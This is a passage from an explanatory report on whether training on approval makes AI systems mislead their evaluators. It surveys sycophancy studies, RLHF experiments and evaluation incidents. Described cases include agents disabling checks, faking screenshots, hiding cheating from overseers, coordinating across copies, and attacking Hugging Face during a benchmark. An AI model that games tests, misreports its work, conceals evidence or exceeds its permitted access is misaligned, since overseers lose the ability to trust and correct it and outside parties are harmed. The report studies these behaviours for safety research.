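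Fear of punishment can discourage falsification or encourage it. A manager who falsifies a record risks dismissal, but so does one who reports missing the target. If supervisors always notice a missed target but rarely notice falsification, punishing missed targets more harshly encourages more falsification. Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices while keeping the sales targets that had encouraged them, and the practices continued. These cases don't show which safeguard matters most. Only the Chicago study compares many places with different opportunities to cheat, and its results on opportunity are correlations.

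### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison between people judged by numbers and trained AI systems is strongest on the evaluator's side. In both cases, someone rewards a record of the work because they can't observe all of the work itself, and those about to fail have the most to gain from changing the record. The comparison is weaker for those being judged. A teacher already wants to keep their job and knows that higher scores will help, while a model may never try the deception that would earn it a reward. A developer can also test the same model thousands of times, read its logs and retrain it, which no school can do with a teacher. These differences mean the human cases may make deception look more likely than it is for AI, but other differences may have the opposite effect. Most teachers apparently didn't cheat even though many could have gotten away with it, probably in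 part because they cared about their students or about being honest, and training on scores doesn't guarantee that a model will care about either. A teacher gives the test once a year, while reinforcement learning can repeat a task many thousands of times and strengthen whatever earns a reward. And when one teacher cheats, a colleague may not, and may report it, but a habit learned in training is present in every copy of the model.

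## Do language models trained on approval learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Researchers can test this more directly in language models than in schools or hospitals, because they can compare the same model before and after training it on approval. The results depend on what counts as misleading. A chatbot can win approval by telling users what they like to hear or by making them believe something false. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether users would withdraw their approval after learning the facts. Someone who enjoys hearing that their poem is brilliant may still enjoy the praise after a friend calls the poem mediocre, but a user who gave a thumbs-up for a flight booking will want to take it back after learning that the airline has no record of them.

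### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found, in existing records of human preferences, that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

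The effect of those preferences on training depends on how they are spread across questions. Suppose raters choose the flattering wrong answer over the correct one in 30% of comparisons. If the share is 30% on every question, the reward model will score the correct answer about 0.85 points higher, and training will favor the truth. But if raters always prefer flattery on three questions in ten and never on the others, training will favor flattery on those questions, as long as the reward model can distinguish them from the others. Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing answers against reward models sometimes made the answers less truthful.

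*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, from models that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants, to find when in training models begin to drop a stated answer if the user objects. This behavior was largely absent from the models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. When the user's objection named a different answer, most of these further-trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as answers they held loosely. The further training includes stages of both imitating examples and learning from preferences, so approval may not be the only cause.

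People seem to reward language models for validating them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 11 models and 2,405 participants, in which the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, and participants preferred and trusted the more validating assistants.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The few users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. The episode shows that a model can pass a test of user approval because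 it is sycophantic, even when that sycophancy makes it unfit to release. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Researchers can isolate that effect by using simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

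In one setting, the user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to respond badly when the model mentioned the error. Over training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination, or it asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

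The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it almost never behaved badly in most of the settings. The training method relied only on random variation in the model's answers to find new behavior. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. This weakens the hope that a well-behaved model won't discover by chance the deception that would earn it a reward, although the simulated users made that reward unusually easy to find.

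In another setting, which resembled therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement scores 1 point with them and −1 with anyone else, while good advice scores 0 with them and 0.5 with anyone else. Good advice for everyone averages 0.49, encouragement for everyone averages −0.96, and encouragement for susceptible users with good advice for the rest averages 0.51. The last policy averages only slightly more than good advice for everyone, but it scores a full point more in each conversation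 with a susceptible user, and training acts on individual conversations. Developers could also easily miss it, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training, which reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, and this could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation, much as imperfect lie detectors did in Cundy and Gleave's study.

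Real users may not behave like these simulated ones, and Williams and colleagues call one of their other settings unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. The result on failed bookings requires an even weaker assumption about users, because none of them can see an error that the interface hides.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a similar blind spot in a simulated shop. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, so they have to ask the assistant. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said the product had the feature. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

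| What the assistant knew | Said the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A model might make these claims because training has confused it about the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each answer to estimate its belief. After RLHF, the model asserted claims far more often, especially those it gave a low probability. They conclude that RLHF had made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about it.

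That is close to lying, but the evidence depends on inferring the assistant's beliefs from its answer probabilities and on using another language model to classify its claims. The training also optimized for the user's immediate satisfaction. Ratings given after the user had unpacked the product would probably have penalized many of the false claims.

### An experiment with paid raters

Something that fools a simulated user may not fool a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore used people to judge the trained models' work.

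The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the programming task, the model writes a program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, which average 34 per problem.

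For reading, Wen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B, and for programming with Deepseek-Coder-7B. They first taught each model to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning with one of three training signals:

- A task-specific reward model for reading, which imitated people's verdicts on arguments for answers to questions like these.
- A general reward model for reading, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.
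- A simple check for programming, which rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming check stands in for a hurried human rater. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The check agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

The final judges were 35 experienced readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and 10 students with Python programming experience. The readers had the passage and 3 minutes per question, while the programmers had 10 minutes and could write tests and run the code. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more when their verdicts were right.

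| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, the readers' error rate ended up above the 50% expected from random guessing.

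If we assume that correctness did not change, the table also shows roughly where the extra approval went. Each newly approved answer raises the raters' error rate if it is wrong and lowers it if it is correct. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so essentially all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the reading task with the task-specific reward model, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

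The raters' extra errors don't seem to come from carelessness. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The error rate went up for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting.

The raters' comments suggest how the models misled them. Before reinforcement learning, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model began writing code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters found it hard to follow and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only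 26.8% of the full set. Before reinforcement learning, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its programs often failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true verdicts. These models became correct more often and misled raters much less. This supports their explanation that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed training signal rather than reinforcement learning in general.

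They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the new model. The new model may have been unable to recognize the errors in its own programs, which would leave nothing for the detector to find.

### What the models and the reward models could not read

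Wen and colleagues said they had studied a standard way of training, without steering the models toward deception. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined their code and disputed this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their copies of the reading model each gave the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

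One of the two major bugs the critique identifies in the reading task is that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not check whether an answer was right. It could reward an argument only for sounding right, and an invented quotation served that purpose as well as a real one.

During training, the other bug cut off the model's input after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. So for most questions, the model could only guess and make its guess sound good.

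The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code, which is harder for raters to read. Chandna and colleagues think this may explain part of the result, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

They then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With roughly the original code, they again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. This time the model learned to read the passage and answer correctly, and accuracy rose to about 70%, from a starting point that they give as 49% in one place and 36% in another.

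To find out which change mattered, they cut the passages again and kept the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage matters a great deal. But even without the passages, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. This fits poorly with the critique's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference too. The test is also narrower than the original claim, because it counts only cases where accuracy falls. A model whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments grow more convincing would pass, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues reported.

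In the version of the critique posted to LessWrong in 2025, Wen's team replied that the limits on the reward model were intentional, because real people with little time can't check a long article either, and earlier research on debate also used judges who hadn't read the full text. They also said they had never prompted a model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They accepted that what counts as intentional is a matter of degree.

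The critique makes the stronger case on whether the training was standard. The original paper doesn't discuss these limits, and a reader would not guess from it that the model had to answer most questions without the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier debate research also had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations. Even the paid raters could consult the passage for three minutes, so the evaluator used in training had less access to the passage than the people it stood in for.

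However, the rerun involved no human raters, covered only one setting, and did not overturn the programming result or the finding that the original models fooled people. Those models had learned to persuade a reward model that couldn't read the passage, and the skill carried over to people who could. Together, the two sets of experiments fit the cost-and-detection model. Training produced persuasive errors when honest work could do little better than guessing and the evaluator could not check it, but produced right answers when the model could find them and the reward model could verify them.

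Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that real products trained on user feedback have already misled people. Carroll also helped lead the experiments with simulated users. But Chandna and colleagues question how often training on the judgments of paid raters, who usually have more time and clearer instructions than users, leads models to act on that incentive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) lends this doubt some support with a small comparison of six open models at two stages of training, which found no evidence that preference training consistently made them fake more.

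### Tired and passive overseers

The paid raters worked carefully and were still misled. People who oversee AI agents in their daily work may be less careful, since an agent may ask for approval dozens of times while they are trying to do something else. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these repeated requests wear down the overseer and can then corrupt the training signal.

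According to a 1983 observation about automation, the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Similarly, people who work with AI agents begin to approve requests without reading them closely. They take a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is right, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

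If the developer then counts each approval as a success and trains on it, the training rewards the agent for whatever a tired person lets through, which might be a confident summary or a plan simplified enough to skim easily. Such outputs make close reading seem even less necessary, so the next round of approvals becomes less informative without anyone having to intend it.

In the earlier cost-and-detection model, if the penalty is 1 point, disguising a failure as a success raises the agent's expected score once the evaluator catches fewer than half of the fakes. If tiredness lowers the evaluator's detection rate from 60% to 30%, deception starts to raise the score even though the agent hasn't become any better at it.

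This position paper reports no experiment in which a model was trained on tired people's approvals. Each step in the argument has some support, but the complete loop is a hypothesis. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which takes much more attention to follow.

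Some of their remedies would also help measure the problem. A company can estimate the detection rate directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its overseers catch. It can check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It can also rotate reviewers, make them take breaks, and avoid assigning reviews to people who benefit when the work is approved. AI-written critiques might also reduce reviewers' workload, if reviewers don't start approving the critiques without reading them.

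### Misled or merely pleased

Most research on sycophancy cannot show whether a model has given the user a new false belief. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that current studies do not evaluate how people perceive the answers. When a model changes a correct answer after the user objects, it says something false that the user already believed. Praise for a bad business plan may give the plan's author a new false belief, or the author may recognize the praise as politeness.

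Trying to please people can lead to misleading them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, validation from a chatbot changed how participants judged their own responsibility and whether they intended to make amends. In another study in the same review, training models to sound warmer led them to make more factual errors and affirm more false beliefs.

The paid raters are the clearest case of people being misled. They had no stake in which answer was right and lost money when they approved a wrong one, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. The failed bookings and the shop assistant's claims also depend on false beliefs, although no real person held them. In all three cases, the evaluator could not fully check the answer or had too little time to. Sycophancy can occur even when the user is able to check the answer, because a user may knowingly reward agreement.

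True answers have some advantage even with people who can't check them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to an AI assistant that argued for either a true or a false answer, and some of them never learned which answers were right. In that group, the assistant succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. A model that has the right answer will therefore usually get more approval by giving it. But if it doesn't have the right answer, a persuasive guess that works half the time may still get more approval than an admission of ignorance.

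The evidence is therefore fairly strong that training on approval can teach a language model to mislead people, but it is much less clear that it usually does. The clearest experiments used small, now old models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with either simulated users or a training signal computed without the relevant facts. More capable models will give the right answer more often, which reduces the need to mislead raters to win approval, but they will probably also mislead more convincingly when they can't. Repeating the study with paid raters on the corrected reading task, using questions that a current model still often gets wrong, would test which effect is larger.

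## Do AI agents tamper with the tests and reports that grade them?

A chatbot can influence a rater only through its answers. An AI agent can also edit files and run programs, which sometimes lets it change the tests that grade its work or the logs that record what it did. Since 2025, evaluators have repeatedly caught agents trying to do this.

This kind of cheating does not always deceive anyone, and it can be common on one task and nearly absent on another. It supports the argument that training on appearances makes deception the default only if it gives an evaluator a false belief and was produced by training on apparent success.

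### Passing the tests without fixing the program

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits. A model may exploit a superficial feature that raters like, such as length, or the biases of whoever judges its work. It may also guess the right answer and then make up the reasoning. An agent can go further and change its environment, for example by rewriting tests or altering logs. Wang and colleagues expect models to move toward changing their environment as optimization gets stronger.

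In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its agent evaluations for cheating. In one of these evaluations, SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix a real bug in open-source software, and automated tests check the fix. In one task, a check inside the software failed under certain conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead of correcting the problem that triggered it. The tests passed, so anyone relying on them would have believed that the bug was fixed.

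CAISI found that o4-mini used fixes that would clearly not have worked in practice to pass five of 498 tasks, or 1%. It found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. In two tasks, o3 looked up how programmers had later fixed the bug. Copying a fix makes the model seem more capable than it is, but the user still gets a working program.

Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI tested on a set of hacking puzzles tried at least once to guess the secret text that proves a solution, and no guess was right. Several models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits didn't affect the scores. A developer who also restores the test files before grading during training won't reward models for editing them.

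A count of successful cheats reflects the quality of the test as well as the model's behavior. In a set of 15 hacking tasks, several models passed without using the software flaw that the task was about, and they tended to find the same few loopholes.

### Cheating in plain sight

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found much higher rates on some tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mostly concerns o3, a model OpenAI released that year. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and it kept the timer from measuring how long this took, so the program seemed both correct and almost infinitely fast.

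The score was false, but o3 described the trick in comments in the code. METR found this openness typical. The result would have misled only someone who saw the score without reading the code. In training, however, the evaluator is often a program that computes a score and ignores the comments.

On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea. Other possible reasons METR gives are that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that it ran them with different supporting software.

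These rates may be too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the records. On runs by an older model, both methods found the same two cases, inspecting scores turned up one more, and reading the records turned up another two. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is about six, one more than the five found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small.

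o3 did some of this cheating even though it could tell that the user would not want it. After it had planned the graphics-chip trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also added various instructions to one task, such as telling o3 not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. o3 still cheated in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

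People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Even so, the comparison suggests that o3 was much more likely than these people to exploit a scoring program.

Cheating also varies by model. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models don't always cheat more.

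### Eleven hours or 270?

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, unusable. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR (2026), the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, could therefore be below, at or above 20 hours.

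| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

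In some of its submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that would reveal information about tests it could not see. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. An evaluator who accepted these scores would have overestimated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold. METR avoided this by looking for cheating, although it may have missed some. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly available model it had tested with the same basic agent software, but did not publish a percentage. It also warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate.

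OpenAI told METR about incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. Concealing evidence is closer to ordinary deception than exploiting a test is, because it is meant to keep overseers from learning what happened. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such overt behavior. METR would worry more if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

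### Faked evidence on difficult tasks

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Some of the incidents METR collected were clear attempts to create a false belief. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done.

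Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error around its own estimate so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. The estimate may have been good, but the wider margin hid how the agent had arrived at it. An analysis of the model's internal activity found signals related to avoiding suspicion, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

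METR documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. The incidents came from company reports and METR's own tests, so they don't show how often agents behave this way. The effect-based definition of deception requires that a model *systematically* create false beliefs, and an isolated incident doesn't establish that.

Secure AI Now reports that 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. If agents had appeared to succeed a quarter of the time, those cheating runs would have made up 4% of all runs, not counting failed attempts to cheat. But 16% is the relevant rate for someone who receives only the work that appears finished.

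METR's *Progress Report* (2026) puts the finding more strongly, saying that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. This fits the prediction that agents gain most from faking success when honest work is likely to fail. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power. The companies could redact information about themselves and withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions.

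The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models were given hacking tasks with explicit limits on what they could do. Common violations included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. In one task that a setup mistake had made impossible, the agent set off a security alert by trying to reach AISI's own evaluation system.

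When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A person who relied on those reports would often have been misinformed. But AISI notes that some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, so it uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

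### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret text as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

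OpenAI first described the motive for the attack as stealing solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to find out how the scoring program worked.

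Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret texts without breaking into anything, so they did not need to steal them. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would read their records and reject any text obtained by the wrong method. They therefore tried to make it look as if they had used the right method. Some tried to substitute an easier target, while others worked on altering their records or tampering with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer made its decisions.

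OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include that check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the secret text it had generated. The agents were trying to fool an evaluator they had inferred from a research paper. This suggests that an agent can start working toward a fake before it has stumbled on one that succeeds, and that agents expecting closer inspection may try to falsify whatever they think the inspector will read.

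In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. At least 20% of the agents in these records expressed interest in altering them, or about 50% under a looser definition. When agents gave a reason for altering the records, it was always to fool an automated scorer, not a person. But one agent described a harmful change to Hugging Face's code in innocent-sounding terms, which could have misled anyone who reviewed it.

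METR did not establish that the agents fooled any scorer. Many stopped abruptly on July 12, probably before they could submit anything, and METR did not closely investigate what the rest submitted. The incident is strong evidence that agents will try to deceive an evaluator, but weaker evidence that they can succeed.

METR examined the records of only those agents that had used the shared message board, so the percentages do not apply to all the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the board were 4% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One agent's discovery quickly changed what hundreds of others did, whereas an ordinary rate of cheating treats each run as separate.

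There was too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents to analyze it. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One agent summarized the harmful code change without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign that the agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

### Did training on apparent success cause it?

The agents in METR's evaluations received no reward for their scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, because the evaluations probably resemble the environments in which developers train models to get high scores. METR adds that instruction-following training usually takes place in other settings. So more of that training, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop the cheating.

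CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described agents that learned during training to pass tests without making the requested change, sometimes by writing the expected answers into the program. This is direct evidence that training rewards such tricks when developers leave loopholes in the tests, as in the smaller experiments with planted loopholes. It doesn't show how much of the cheating in later evaluations comes from those rewards.

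AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt cheating more often. It concluded that the details of a model's training, including training meant to make it behave well, matter a great deal. These results don't settle whether more capable models turn to more serious kinds of cheating, as Wang and colleagues expect.

Other causes probably contribute. A hacking task already requires the model to break into something, and METR suggests that a model may treat such a task as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. An agent has no honest way to succeed at an impossible task, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym had usually received one. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may help explain why so many followed requests from other agents.

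Exploiting tests might also lead to wider misbehavior. Wang and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for harmless-looking shortcuts may learn a general strategy of manipulating the evaluator instead of doing the task, and that this can lead it to conceal what it is doing. GPT-5.6 Sol both exploited tests and tried to hide misbehavior, but finding both in one model doesn't show that one led to the other.

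METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how training produced the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to trace the motives behind serious incidents to the conditions of training and use, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

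## Will honesty learned on checkable cases carry over to uncheckable ones?

Developers can still check much of what an AI system does. They can rerun a program, restore edited test files, or set tasks whose answers they already know. If they train a model to report truthfully in those cases, it may go on reporting truthfully when nobody can check.

This reply to the argument for deception depends on generalization, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

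### Why honesty might be the easiest habit to learn

Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a model trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor in the SmartVault example must already represent any tampering with the camera. The model may most naturally answer by stating what it has worked out, since also working out what a mistaken person would say seems to take extra effort.

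Language models have another advantage, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rates their answers. In that writing, people tell the truth, lie and correct one another. A model that can already tell an honest report from a misleading one may need only a few examples to learn which kind its developers want. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this hope in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. If the feedback is nearly right, the simplest pattern that fits it may be the behavior the developers intended, and a model that learns this pattern won't reproduce the raters' occasional mistakes.

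Neural networks tend to learn patterns that hold up in new cases. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, uses this fact against the claim that training will probably produce a scheming AI because more possible goals lead to scheming than to good behavior. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all the other problems wrong.

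A network can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. These networks were nearly perfect in training but less than 53% accurate on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

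Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens habits without necessarily making the model want reward. If he is right, a habit of reporting what happened could persist even where a lie would score higher. Bad habits can spread too. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways.

All this makes it unlikely that a model would be honest whenever people can check and behave arbitrarily otherwise. Christiano and colleagues had already assumed that ordinary training methods would prevent this kind of behavior, such as answering correctly in every year except 2022 and saying "banana" that year. They worried instead that a model might learn a rule that is as regular as honesty and fits the same examples.

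Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In the wild, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope think this is harmless, because a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. That answer works for frogs as long as most black dots are flies, but an AI that does work people can't check will often be in situations where what is true differs from what looks true to a person. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a response to another essay by the same pair, similarly objects that what a model cares about may match people's wishes in training but stop matching them when circumstances change.

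### Two reporters with the same score

In the SmartVault example, a model predicts the camera footage, and developers add a "reporter" that can use the model's internal computations to answer questions about the room. They train the reporter only on scenes that people understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of facts in which the probability of each fact depends on others. The person's net might have a single entry for the diamond's location, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. A *direct translator* finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into the person's terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude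 from the actions and the predicted video alone.

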